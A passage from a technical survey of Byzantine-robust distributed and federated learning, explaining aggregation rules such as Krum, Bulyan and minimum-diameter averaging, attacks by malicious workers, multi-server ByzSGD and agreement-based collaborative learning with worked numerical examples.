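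If the remaining error comes from making all workers use one model, they can share only part of the model instead. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), each worker fits its own final layer and sends gradients only for the layers below. The server combines these gradients with a robust rule. If one set of shared layers can suit every honest worker, the error bound has no lasting term for differences between workers. However, this method produces a separate model for each worker, so it doesn't help when the server must produce a single model.

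### From one local step to a finished model

Workers can take K local steps per round, as they usually do in federated learning. This is a middle ground between sending one gradient per round and sending one finished model. Each worker sends the total change in its parameters, and the server combines these changes and adds the result to the shared model.

As K grows, the honest models move farther apart within a round, an effect called *client drift*. The table shows the two honest workers from earlier, which start at 0.01, near the top of the hump on the W-shaped curve, and use a step size of 0.1. Their losses are tilted by 0.05w and −0.05w. For comparison, the middle column shows results with the same tilts on the bowl 4w², which curves as sharply as the valleys of the W.

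| Local steps K | Distance between the workers on the bowl | Distance on the W-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.012 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.013 | 0.63 |
| 20 | 0.013 | 1.99 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 2.01 |

After one local step, the shape of the loss makes no difference. With more steps, the workers' models soon stop drifting on the bowl-shaped loss, but on the W-shaped loss they are in opposite valleys by step 20. The server then has to make the same choice as in a vote over finished models.

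Drift also affects convex losses when their curvatures differ between workers, even without attackers. Suppose one worker has the loss w²/2 and another has 9(w − 10)²/2. Their average loss is lowest at w = 9. With step size 0.1 and plain averaging, repeated rounds settle at 9 for K = 1, at 7.1 for K = 5 and at 5.3 for K = 20. The second worker gets most of the way to its minimum at 10 in a single step, so further local steps mainly pull the average toward the first worker's minimum at 0.

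Data and Diggavi believed theirs was the first Byzantine-resilient SGD method with local steps. Their error bound grows in proportion to K, and the method requires fewer than a quarter of the participating workers to be Byzantine. Their *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) also has a one-quarter limit but no local steps, so local steps don't seem to be the reason for the limit.

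Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. In their bound for non-convex losses, the part of the error that Byzantine workers cause, and that more rounds can't remove, is of order

$$\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+G^2\right)$$

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise. More local steps reduce the first term because each worker's update averages K noisy gradients. They don't reduce the second, which comes from differences in data.

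The two results are compatible, since both are upper bounds and the newer one requires smaller steps as K grows. If the server adds the combined update at full size, the local step size can be at most 1/(36LK), where L limits how fast the gradient changes. A worker's K steps then move it no farther than 1/(36L) times the largest gradient it encounters. The local models barely move apart, so the K gradients are almost K samples at the same point. With L = 10, a worker that takes 10,000 local steps would need a step size below 0.0000003. The theorem therefore does not cover workers that train to completion, which need much larger steps to make meaningful progress in one round.

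Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues varied K, the number of local steps per round, from 5 to 35 and made the local step size proportional to 1/K. They used 150 workers, of which 30 were Byzantine on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and 15 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under the stronger attacks rose with K. However, workers with K = 35 computed seven times as many gradients per round as those with K = 5, so the comparison favours larger K when communication is the main constraint and is less informative when computation is.

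Federated servers also tend to contact only some of the workers in each round, and a small random sample can contain a Byzantine majority. By the paper's calculation, if 15 of 150 workers are Byzantine, the server should sample at least 26 workers per round to have a 99% chance that no sample in 500 rounds has a Byzantine majority. In a test with 30 Byzantine workers, training failed when the server sampled fewer than 30 workers per round.

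Another approach is to correct the drift instead of limiting the steps. In DRAG, a method from *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), each worker turns its update g towards a reference direction r, a running average of past updates:

$$v=(1-\lambda)\,g+\lambda\,\frac{\|g\|}{\|r\|}\,r,\qquad \lambda=c\,(1-\cos\angle(g,r))$$

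An update that already points along r doesn't change. With c = 0.5, an update at right angles to r becomes an equal mix of its own direction and r's. Byzantine workers can skip this correction, and their updates can also distort the running average. The Byzantine-resilient version, BR-DRAG, therefore requires a small, vetted dataset on the server to compute r. Xiao and colleagues prove that it converges on non-convex losses under a looser limit than usual on the share of malicious workers.

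## Poor minima that robust aggregation still allows

On the tilted W-shaped loss (w² − 1)² + 0.2w, the gradient is zero at three points. The top of the hump, near 0.05, has a loss of about 1.0. The bottom of the right valley has a loss of about 0.2, and the bottom of the left valley about −0.2. A server that trains on a non-convex loss could aim for any of four things:

- a small gradient, which even the top of the hump has
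- an approximate local minimum, which excludes the hump but allows the right valley
- a good local minimum, such as the bottom of the left valley
- a model that behaves well, even on inputs that the loss doesn't measure

For non-convex losses, the theorems on the coordinate-wise median and on worker momentum guarantee only a small gradient, as do the 2026 results on private training by Islamov, Xiang and their colleagues.

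### False minima near saddle points

Without attackers, gradient descent rarely stops at a local maximum or saddle point, because small deviations from such a point grow with each step. *Defending Against Saddle Point Attack in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2019) shows that Byzantine workers can prevent this growth. The paper assumes that a robust rule keeps the server's gradient estimate within Δ of the true gradient and attackers can choose any error up to that size.

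One of their examples is the W-shaped curve at a quarter of its height, (w² − 1)²/4, whose slope is w³ − w. Between −Δ and Δ the slope is never steeper than Δ, so the attackers can cancel it and stop the server from moving. If Δ is 0.1, every point from −0.1 to 0.1 becomes a false minimum with a loss of about 0.25, while the true minima have zero loss. On the bowl w²/2, the same attackers could also hold w anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, but the loss there is at most 0.005 because the bowl's slope is small only near its minimum.

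With one parameter, a run has to start near the hump to get stuck. With more parameters, gradient descent can lead the model to a saddle point by itself. Near the origin, the loss in the other example is

$$F(w_1,w_2)=\tfrac12 w_1^2-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}w_2^2$$

Exact gradient descent pulls w₁ towards 0 and multiplies w₂ by 1 + γλ at every step. With λ = 1 and a step size γ of 0.1, a w₂ of 0.001 grows to 1 in 73 steps. But while w₂ is at most Δ/λ, the attackers can cancel the slope in the w₂ direction. Then w₂ stays where it is, w₁ shrinks to 0, and the run ends near the saddle point.

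The usual remedy for saddle points is to move the parameters a short random distance whenever the gradient is small. In this example with Δ = 0.1, a random move of length 0.1 or less always leaves w₂ inside the trap. If the server instead moves to a random point within distance 1 of the saddle, w₂ is still inside the trap about 13% of the time.

### Repeated random pushes

Yin and colleagues therefore use larger pushes and try several of them. Their algorithm, ByzantinePGD (for "perturbed gradient descent"), works as follows:

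1. The server runs gradient descent with a robust aggregation rule until the combined gradient is no longer than 3Δ.
2. It adds a random vector of length at most r to the parameters and continues gradient descent for a limited number of steps.
3. If the parameters travel at least a distance R after the push, the server concludes that it was at a saddle point and returns to step 1 from the new position.
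4. Otherwise it goes back to the point before the push and tries another one. If several pushes in a row fail, it outputs that point.

In the example, five independent pushes would all land in the trap only about once in 30,000 attempts. This holds only if the attackers can't predict the server's random numbers. The server measures the distance travelled instead of the fall in the loss, so it doesn't need workers to report losses, which Byzantine workers could falsify.

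The guarantee covers both slope and curvature. Let λ_min be the curvature of the loss in the direction where it bends downwards most, which is negative on a hump or at an ordinary saddle point and never negative at a minimum. With high probability, the output satisfies

$$\|\nabla F\|\le 4\Delta,\qquad \lambda_{\min}\ge -C\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\log\frac{10}{\Delta}$$

after a number of steps of order 1/Δ², up to a logarithmic factor. This is an approximate local minimum, but the theorem doesn't say how good a minimum it is.

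The constant C is 1900(L + √ρ), where L limits how fast the gradient changes and ρ limits how fast the curvature changes. Since the loss's downward curvature can never exceed L, the curvature bound is informative only when it is smaller than L. Even with a single parameter, that requires Δ to be about 10⁻¹² or less. Yin and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the theorem is better evidence of how the error scales than of what happens in a particular network.

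They also prove that, for some losses, any algorithm using such inexact gradients outputs a point with a gradient longer than Δ/2 and a downward curvature greater than √Δ/2. If Δ is 0.0001, √Δ is 0.01 and Δ^(2/5) is about 0.025, so the gap between this limit and the guarantee is modest, ignoring constants and the number of parameters.

The aggregation rule determines Δ, and the best choice depends on the number of parameters d. Yin and colleagues also analyse *iterative filtering*, which repeatedly removes outlying gradients. With m examples per worker and a Byzantine share α, the attackers' contribution to Δ is of order α√d/√m for the median and √α/√m for filtering. For α = 0.1, m = 10,000 and a million parameters, these expressions equal 1 for the median and 0.003 for filtering. With one parameter, the median does better, at 0.001 against 0.003. The theorem for filtering requires that at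 most a quarter of the workers be Byzantine.

### Excluding workers with a consistent bias

ByzantinePGD needs every worker to use all its data at every step, which keeps the honest gradients close together. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) proposes SafeguardSGD, which works with ordinary noisy gradients. The server keeps a running total of each worker's gradients. At every step it finds a worker whose total lies within a set threshold of the totals of more than half the workers, and uses that total as a reference. It excludes any worker whose total is more than twice the threshold away from the reference. It then averages the remaining workers' gradients, adds a little random noise to help the model leave saddle points, and takes the step.

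A consistent bias that looks ordinary at any single step shows up in the totals, as it does in averages over many steps. Attackers who stay below the threshold can avoid exclusion, but the proof shows that they then have little effect on convergence.

The server keeps two totals for each worker, one over a short period and one over a longer one, and resets them at regular intervals. The proof needs both because escaping a saddle point takes more steps than making progress where the gradient is large.

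For any Byzantine share α below one half, the number of steps required is of order

$$T=\frac{d\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\epsilon^4}\left(\alpha^2+\frac1n\right)$$

up to logarithmic factors. At a fixed fraction of those steps, at least, the gradient is no longer than ε and λ_min is at least −√ε. SafeguardSGD therefore also finds approximate local minima, and unlike ByzantinePGD it can make ε as small as the designer likes by running longer. The proof assumes that honest workers all estimate the same gradient at every step, with errors of limited length.

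With 100 workers, 10 Byzantine workers double the number of steps in this bound, and 40 multiply it by 17. The factor d makes the bound very large for neural networks. If d is a million, ε is 0.01, the starting loss is 1 above the minimum and 10 of the 100 workers are Byzantine, the formula gives two trillion steps. If only a small gradient is required, the factor d disappears and the formula gives two million steps.

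In experiments, the method worked in far fewer steps. Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 140 passes over the data, with four of ten workers Byzantine. Krum can't tolerate four, so its results in the table are for three Byzantine workers. Training on the honest gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum |
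|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A little is enough" | 91.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 22.4% |
| Reversed gradients | 92.1% | 22.0% | 59.7% | 70.9% |
| Gradients from 1,000 steps earlier | 91.4% | 29.4% | 74.4% | 79.3% |
| Gradients from false labels | 92.4% | 31.9% | 83.1% | 83.5% |
| Reversed gradients at 0.6 of their length | 89.3% | 21.4% | 23.1% | 28.7% |

SafeguardSGD didn't detect the workers that sent old gradients or used false labels, but including them did no harm. Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the attack in the last row to stay just below the thresholds, and the server never detected it. On CIFAR-100, this attack reduced accuracy to 60%, compared with 66% to 69% under the other four attacks.

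These results are about excluding attackers and don't test whether the method escapes saddle points. Allen-Zhu and colleagues remark that the noise in SGD is usually enough to escape them in practice. To set the thresholds, the server also needs to run the task on an honest worker beforehand.

A method that judges workers by past behaviour works only if they keep the same identity. A Byzantine worker that leaves and rejoins under a new name gets a clean record, a serious weakness in open training runs such as Agora's, where hundreds of nodes came and went. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also tested a version that readmits all workers every six passes over the data. It tolerates some exchange of identities and stayed accurate under the "a little is enough" attack.

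### One wrong coordinate among a million

Attackers can also move a model from a good minimum to a worse one by pushing a single parameter far enough. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) show that distance-based rules such as Krum allow this when the model has many parameters.

Suppose the honest gradients vary independently, with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates. The squared distance between two of them is then about 2dσ². A Byzantine worker sends the honest average, but with one coordinate shifted by B. Its squared distance to an honest gradient is about

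$$d\sigma^2+B^2$$

As long as B is below σ√d, the false gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to each other. With a million parameters, the attacker can shift one coordinate by almost 1,000σ and still submit the gradient that looks most typical by distance.

Suppose one of the million parameters follows the tilted W-shaped loss and is at the bottom of the deeper left valley. If σ is 0.01, a distance-based rule can accept a gradient with an error of nearly 10 in that coordinate. The steepest slope between the valley and the hump is about 1.7, so the attacker can easily overcome it. With a step size of 0.1, two false gradients move the parameter from −1.02 to about 0.95, in the right valley. The parameter will stay there even if the attacker then behaves honestly, whereas if the loss were convex, later honest gradients would bring it back. With only 100 parameters, the largest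 error would be 0.1, too small to push the parameter over the hump.

El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault built a simple attack that exploits this weakness. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, it was highly effective against existing robust aggregation rules, and the resulting models performed poorly.

### Weak and strong resilience

In a later paper, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, turn the problem into two formal definitions. An aggregation rule has *weak Byzantine resilience* if training converges with probability 1 to a point where the gradient is zero, despite f Byzantine workers. It has *strong Byzantine resilience* if, in addition, for every coordinate i there is an honest gradient G such that

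$$\mathbb E\,|R_i-G_i| = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

where R is the rule's output. The definition treats the spread of the whole gradient as fixed, so 1/√d corresponds to the typical spread of one coordinate, σ in the example. Strong resilience thus reduces the possible error in one coordinate from about σ√d to about σ.

Weak resilience gives only a small gradient. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe strong resilience as protection against bad minima, but the definition limits the error of each step, not the loss of the final model. On the tilted curve, a run that starts at 2 will still end in the shallower right valley. A run at 0.049, just left of the top of the hump, would normally slide into the deeper valley, but an error of 0.01 is enough to send it into the right valley instead.

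### How Bulyan works

*Bulyan* is the rule that El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault designed to achieve strong resilience. It combines selection by distance with a median for each coordinate:

1. The server applies a rule such as Krum to all n gradients, moves the chosen one to a separate list, and repeats this with the remaining gradients until the list contains n − 2f.
2. For each coordinate, it finds the median of the values in the list.
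3. It averages the n − 4f values closest to that median.

If the rule in the first step produces a new vector, as the geometric median does, the server picks the submitted gradient closest to that vector (*FedGraM*, 2025).

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. Its list of selected gradients then contains at least 2f + 3, of which at most f are Byzantine, so honest values are always in the majority. Some versions stop after selecting n − 2f − 2 gradients, because Krum needs at least 2f + 3 to choose from and fewer would remain in the last rounds. With 100 workers, Bulyan tolerates 24 Byzantine ones, compared with 48 for Krum and 49 for the median.

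Suppose 11 workers, two of them Byzantine, train the model with a parameter in the left valley of the tilted curve. Bulyan's list contains seven gradients, which in the worst case include both false ones. The values for that parameter might then be −10, −10, −0.010, −0.002, 0.001, 0.005 and 0.012. Bulyan averages the three values closest to the median of −0.002 and gets about 0.001, so the parameter barely moves. Krum alone could have returned −10.

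El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault report that under their attack, Bulyan trained as well as if the server had used only honest gradients, although the workers needed larger batches. Bulyan's server computation grows as n²d because it compares every pair of workers, while the median's grows as nd.

Bulyan also uses fewer gradients than averaging does, which slows training even without an attack. To reduce this slowdown, El-Mhamdi and colleagues developed multi-Bulyan, which averages several of Krum's best candidates in each round of selection. They estimate its speed relative to averaging at (n − 2f − 2)/n, or about 49% for 39 workers and f = 9. The *Supplementary proofs* for AggregaThor, which combines the same two methods, use the square root of this ratio, which gives 70%. The estimates differ because they are based on different assumptions about how much averaging more gradients speeds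 up SGD.

A more serious limitation is that Bulyan inherits Krum's condition on noise, as *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) points out. With 39 workers and f = 9, Bulyan's guarantee requires the true gradient to be more than 18 times as long as the typical error of an honest worker's gradient. This condition fails near a minimum or a saddle point unless the noise vanishes along with the gradient. The guarantee therefore often doesn't hold where a small error can determine whether training reaches a good or a poor minimum.

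### Small errors in every coordinate

Attackers can also spread their error evenly across coordinates. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) introduced the attack of that name, which shifts every coordinate by about one standard deviation (σ). With a million parameters, the total length of this error is about 1,000σ, the same as an error of 1,000σ in a single coordinate. Strong resilience doesn't exclude the evenly spread error because it limits each coordinate separately.

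The attackers can estimate how much the honest messages vary from their own workers' data, without seeing those messages. They then calculate how far they can shift their own values while a few honest workers probably still lie further out in the same direction. With 24 Byzantine workers out of 50, two such honest workers are enough to give the attackers' side a majority, and the attackers can shift by 1.75 standard deviations. The median then lies at or near the attackers' value.

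Such a narrow majority can occur even under Bulyan, which limits attackers to a quarter of the workers, because its selection step can raise their share. With 51 workers and f = 12, the step selects 27 gradients. If all 12 false gradients are among them, the attackers supply 44% of the values used for the median. The false gradients have a good chance of being selected because they are identical and close to the mean, and Krum favours vectors with close neighbours.

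Baruch and colleagues report that the attack also works against Bulyan. In their experiments, corrupting 20% of the workers reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%.

The attack by Baruch and colleagues requires little more than computing a mean and a standard deviation, so it also weakens El-Mhamdi and colleagues' suggestion that weak resilience may be enough against attackers with ordinary computers. They estimate that finding the most harmful gradient a distance-based rule would accept could take about 10²⁰ operations per step, for 100 workers and a billion parameters, but attackers don't need the most harmful gradient.

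Later defences against this attack rely on memory of past gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that robust rules withstood the attack once workers sent momentum. SafeguardSGD also withstood it, but Allen-Zhu and colleagues didn't compare it with Bulyan.

Baruch and colleagues also inserted backdoors into MNIST and CIFAR-10 models, using 20% of the workers and shifts within the range that the defences accept, without reducing accuracy. A model with a backdoor can be at a local minimum with a low loss, so even a guarantee of reaching a good minimum wouldn't rule out a backdoor.

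## Replacing the trusted server with several servers

All the methods so far rely on an honest server. A robust aggregation rule offers no protection if the server is Byzantine, because it can ignore the workers and publish any model. One remedy is to run several servers and assume that at most f of them are Byzantine. The honest servers then have to agree on a model, at least roughly, without trusting one another.

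### Keeping the servers identical

The standard way to replicate a service is *state machine replication*. All copies start in the same state and apply the same updates in the same order, so the honest copies stay identical and an exact-match vote over them is safe. Before each update, the copies run a consensus protocol so that all honest copies agree on the update even if others send false messages. *Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2025) describes a similar method for machines that learn without a server. The machines first agree on the full set of vectors they sent, then each applies the same deterministic rule to that set and gets the same result.

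*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) notes that reaching consensus despite f Byzantine machines takes f + 1 rounds of messages if messages always arrive within a known time. Tolerating ten Byzantine machines would thus take 11 rounds for every training step. If messages can take any length of time, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus, even when only one machine may fail.

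The messages are also large. In *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) point out that gradients and models can take up hundreds of megabytes, and that the network is already the bottleneck in distributed training. The largest model they test has 63 million parameters and takes up 239 megabytes. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who designed LiuBei, add that state machine replication needs several workers to compute on the same batch of data, which is a problem when the data are private.

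Training only requires every honest server to end up with a good model. The servers' models don't have to be identical, so this is an easier problem than consensus.

### How servers drift apart

Servers that skip consensus may act on different messages. In an *asynchronous* network, where messages can take any length of time, a server can't tell a slow worker from a Byzantine one that stays silent. Waiting for all n workers might take forever, so the server proceeds after n − f messages. Another server may proceed with messages from a different set of n − f workers.

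Suppose two servers both hold w = 0, the top of the hump on the W-shaped loss (w² − 1)². Four honest workers report noisy slopes of −0.2, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and each server waits for three. One server receives the first three, with a median of −0.1, and the other receives the last three, with a median of 0.1. With a step size of 0.1, the servers move to 0.01 and −0.01. If each then follows the exact slope at its own position, 17 more steps take them to about 0.995 and −0.995, in opposite valleys.

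Once the servers are far apart, they can't usefully share gradients. The slope is −1.5 at w = 0.5 and 1.5 at w = −0.5. These average to zero, although neither point is stationary, and a server at 0.5 that used the slope from −0.5 would move towards the hump. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that when the loss is non-convex, one machine's gradients may be irrelevant to another unless the machines reach agreement. If the loss were strongly convex, the two servers would descend to the same minimum even without communicating.

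### The scatter and gather phases of ByzSGD

ByzSGD, the algorithm in *Genuinely Distributed Byzantine Machine Learning*, lets the servers drift a little and then draws them back together. As in LiuBei, all honest servers start from the same random model. Training then proceeds in steps, which make up the *scatter phase*:

1. Each server sends its model to every worker.
2. Each worker takes the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive, computes a gradient at that point and sends it to every server.
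3. Each server combines the first gradients to arrive and updates its own model.

The servers don't communicate with each other during these steps. Once every T steps (333 in the experiments), they enter the *gather phase*. Each server sends its model to the other servers, then replaces its own with the coordinate-wise median of the first models to arrive.

The servers combine gradients using *minimum-diameter averaging* (MDA). Given q gradients, up to f of them false, MDA finds the group of q − f gradients with the smallest distance between its two most distant members, and averages that group. In the earlier example with five honest slopes near −1.5 and two false slopes of 10, MDA discards both 10s and averages the five honest slopes.

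MDA tolerates noisier gradients than Krum. In El-Mhamdi and colleagues' tests with batches of 100 examples and one Byzantine worker, the honest gradients met MDA's noise condition but not Multi-Krum's. However, MDA has to search for the most compact group of gradients, which is practical only with few workers or few attackers.

ByzSGD needs at least 3f + 1 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones. With n workers, a server that waits for n − f gradients may miss f honest ones and receive f false ones. That leaves it with n − 2f honest gradients, which outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f. The same reasoning applies to the servers, but drawing their models together takes one extra server, so tolerating f Byzantine servers requires at least 3f + 2.

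Sending every model to every worker and every gradient to every server also increases traffic. With 20 workers and six servers, each step takes 120 model transfers and 120 gradient transfers, six times as many as with one server. For the 239-megabyte network, that is about 57 gigabytes per step.

### How medians draw the servers together

Suppose there are five servers, one of them Byzantine, and each takes the median of four models, which is the average of the middle two. The honest servers hold 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2. The Byzantine server can pull a median down to 0.85 at the lowest, by sending a very low number to a server that also receives 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0. It can push a median up to 1.1 at the highest. One exchange therefore shrinks the range of the honest servers' values from 0.4 to at most 0.25.

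An exchange doesn't always bring the honest servers' models closer together. Suppose these servers hold 0.8, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.2, and the Byzantine server sends a low number to the first two and a high number to the others. If each honest server also receives both copies of its own value and one copy of the other value, its median equals its old model. But if every honest server happens to receive both 0.8s and one 1.2, all the medians lie between 0.8 and 1.0.

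El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that an exchange never increases the range of any parameter, and that it shrinks the range on average if every pattern of message delivery has some chance of occurring. An adversary who controls delays could violate this condition by always choosing a pattern that keeps the servers' parameters apart.

New gradients push the servers apart again. If Δ_t is the range of the honest models at step t, added up over all parameters, and γ_t is the step size, then

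$$\mathbb E[\Delta_{t+1}] \le (c + A\gamma_t)\,\Delta_t + B\gamma_t$$

where c is below 1 and A and B are constants. With c = 0.9 and A = B = 1, for example, the bound settles at about 0.11 for a step size of 0.01 and at about 0.01 for a step size of 0.001. As the step size goes to zero, so does the distance between the servers.

The same coordinate-wise median can fail on independently trained models because they may lie in different valleys, with a hump between them, or have their units in different orders. The servers' models start identical, so their units are in the same order. They also follow similar gradients, because the workers compute the gradients at medians of the servers' models. A shared start alone wouldn't keep most networks in the same valley, as experiments by Frankle and colleagues showed, but the servers' regular exchanges counteract the drift. When the servers hold models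 between 0.98 and 1.01 on the W-shaped curve, any median also lies in that range, far from the hump.

The convergence theorem doesn't assume convexity. Its conclusion is that the gradient goes to zero at every honest server, but it also requires the gradient to stay above a fixed level, which is at least 9(n − f) times the largest error in an honest worker's gradient, or 126 times with 14 honest workers. The gradient can't do both, so the theorem is better evidence of progress while the gradient is large than of convergence to a stationary point.

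### ByzSGD in experiments

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested ByzSGD with up to 20 workers and six servers, mainly by training a network with 1.8 million parameters on CIFAR-10. Without an attack, the slowest version took about 32% longer than ordinary training to reach 60% accuracy, and final accuracy was about 5% lower.

They also built a faster version for synchronous networks, in which messages arrive within a known time. Between gather phases, each worker requests a model from only one server and tests it before using it. One test, also part of LiuBei, divides the change in the worker's gradient by the distance the model should have moved, and rejects the model if the ratio is high compared with earlier ones. Another test rejects models that are too far from the worker's own prediction. This version needs only 2f + 1 workers, but still needs 3f + 2 servers. It completed up to 70% more updates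 per second than the asynchronous version.

The "a little is enough" attack clearly reduced accuracy once more than 20% of the workers were Byzantine. With eight Byzantine workers, the most tested, accuracy fell from 67% to about 40%. The test used at most 20 workers, so eight exceeded the asynchronous version's limit but not the synchronous version's. The honest gradients were also noisier than MDA's guarantee allows. Larger batches made training more robust.

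In a separate test with one Byzantine server, ByzSGD still reached high accuracy. The server attacked by reversing its model, replacing the parameters with random numbers, setting a tenth of them to zero, or multiplying them all by 1.035. None of these attacks is designed specifically to keep the honest servers' models apart, which is the main danger on a non-convex loss.

### Learning as a form of agreement

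Workers and servers don't have to be separate. In *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle*, each of n nodes has its own data and model, and any f of them may be Byzantine. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that learning in this setting is equivalent to a simpler problem in which nodes only have to bring their vectors close together.

They call the simpler problem *averaging agreement*. Each honest node starts with a vector x_i and ends with a vector y_i. Let Δ be the largest distance between two honest nodes' vectors, and let a bar denote the honest average. An algorithm achieves C-averaging agreement if, for any whole number N that the user chooses,

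$$\mathbb E\,\Delta(y)^2 \le \frac{\Delta(x)^2}{4^N}, \qquad \mathbb E\,\|\bar y-\bar x\|^2 \le C^2\,\Delta(x)^2$$

Suppose four honest nodes start with the values 0, 1, 2 and 5 and run a deterministic algorithm with N = 3 and C = 0.5. Their final values must be within 5/8 of one another, and their average, initially 2, may move by at most 2.5.

*Collaborative learning* requires the honest models w_i to end close together, at a point where the honest nodes' average loss F_H has a small gradient. For any δ > 0 that the user chooses, C-collaborative learning requires

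$$\mathbb E\,\Delta(w)^2 \le \delta^2, \qquad \mathbb E\,\|\nabla F_H(\bar w)\|^2 \le (1+\delta)^2C^2K^2$$

Here K is the largest difference between two honest nodes' true gradients at the same point, a measure of heterogeneity. The losses must be smooth and non-negative but need not be convex.

An agreement algorithm becomes a learning algorithm when the nodes start from the same model and run agreement twice per training step. They first run it on their gradients, which brings the gradients closer together as training goes on because N increases with the logarithm of the step number. Each node then updates its model with its own version of the agreed gradient. The second run is on the models and halves the distance between them, which serves the same purpose as ByzSGD's gather phase. At the end, all nodes return their models from the same randomly chosen step.

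Conversely, a learning algorithm can be used to solve agreement. To agree on vectors x_i, each node runs the algorithm with the loss ‖w − x_i‖². The gradient of this loss is 2(w − x_i), so K is 2Δ(x). The gradient of the average loss at w̄ is 2(w̄ − x̄), so the learning guarantee keeps w̄ within about CΔ(x) of x̄. Any limit on agreement is therefore also a limit on learning.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues give two agreement algorithms for asynchronous networks. The first, in which nodes repeatedly exchange vectors and apply MDA to them, requires n ≥ 6f + 1. The second requires only n ≥ 3f + 1. It uses *reliable broadcast*, a protocol that prevents a Byzantine node from sending different vectors to different nodes. Additional messages ensure that any two honest nodes receive largely the same set of vectors. Each honest node then applies a trimmed mean to the vectors it received.

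The table shows the value of C that their theorems give for 100 nodes when each node waits for n − f vectors. A smaller C is better.

| Byzantine nodes out of 100 | Lowest possible C | MDA | Trimmed mean with reliable broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 0.38 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 33 | 0.99 | no guarantee | 16 |

MDA is close to the best possible when there are few attackers, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the share of attackers nears its limit of one node in six. When C is above 1, the guarantee allows the average to move farther than the largest distance between any two honest nodes' starting vectors.

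No asynchronous algorithm can tolerate a third of the nodes being Byzantine. Suppose nodes A and B are honest and start with 0 and 1, while C is Byzantine. C sends 0 to A and 1 to B, and the messages between A and B are slow. A would see the same messages if B were a silent Byzantine node and C an honest node that also started with 0. A therefore can't wait for B and must output 0, the value both honest nodes would have in that case. By the same reasoning, B must output 1, so their values never get any closer. In a synchronous network, the requirements of the two algorithms fall to n ≥ 4f + 1 and n ≥ 2f + 1.

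El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured the speed of both algorithms with ten nodes, set up to tolerate one Byzantine node. Compared with plain averaging among all nodes, the MDA version was at most 1.7 times slower when the nodes' data came from one source, and almost three times that when it came from different sources. The version with reliable broadcast was slightly more than ten times slower with data from one source and about twice that with data from different sources. The slowdown was greatest for small models, since plain averaging left much of the network's capacity unused.

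### What the agreed vector may look like

An older problem, *approximate agreement*, also requires the results to lie in the convex hull of the honest vectors, the smallest convex shape that contains them. For vectors with d entries, tolerating f Byzantine nodes under this requirement takes more than (d + 2)f nodes in total. A group training a model with a million parameters would therefore need more than a million nodes to tolerate even one Byzantine node, which is unrealistic.

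Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning*, propose instead using the smallest ball that contains all the honest vectors. The result must lie within c times the ball's radius from its centre. Setting c = 1 still gives limits that depend on d. With c slightly below √2, an honest majority is enough when one server combines the vectors. MDA and the geometric median also meet the condition, each with its own value of c.

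This condition limits the distance from the honest models, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. In the earlier example with the models (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median, (0, 0, 0), was worse than all three. It is outside their convex hull, a triangle, but inside the ball, because it is 0.58 from the centre and the radius is 0.82. The ball condition is therefore much more useful when regular exchanges keep the honest models close together.

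Cambus and colleagues (2025) prove that nodes may never converge under a robust rule that selects the group with the smallest diameter and takes its geometric median instead of its average. A median can leave two groups of nodes where they were, as in the example with 0.8 and 1.2.

One proposed method has each node compute two boxes. For the first, the node discards the most extreme values in each coordinate, which leaves an interval that must lie within the honest range. The second is the smallest box that contains the geometric medians of all groups of n − f vectors. The node then moves to the middle of their overlap. This method converges, but its error bound grows with 2√d, which is 2,000 for a model with a million parameters. In tests with ten nodes, one of them Byzantine, and different data on each node, it reached over 78% accuracy in all settings.

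### Exchanging models with only a few others

When every node sends its model to every other, the number of messages grows as n². *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) reduces this to order n log n. After each training step, every node requests models from s randomly chosen nodes and uses a robust rule to combine them with its own. Because nodes request models instead of accepting whatever arrives, Byzantine nodes can't flood everyone with false ones.

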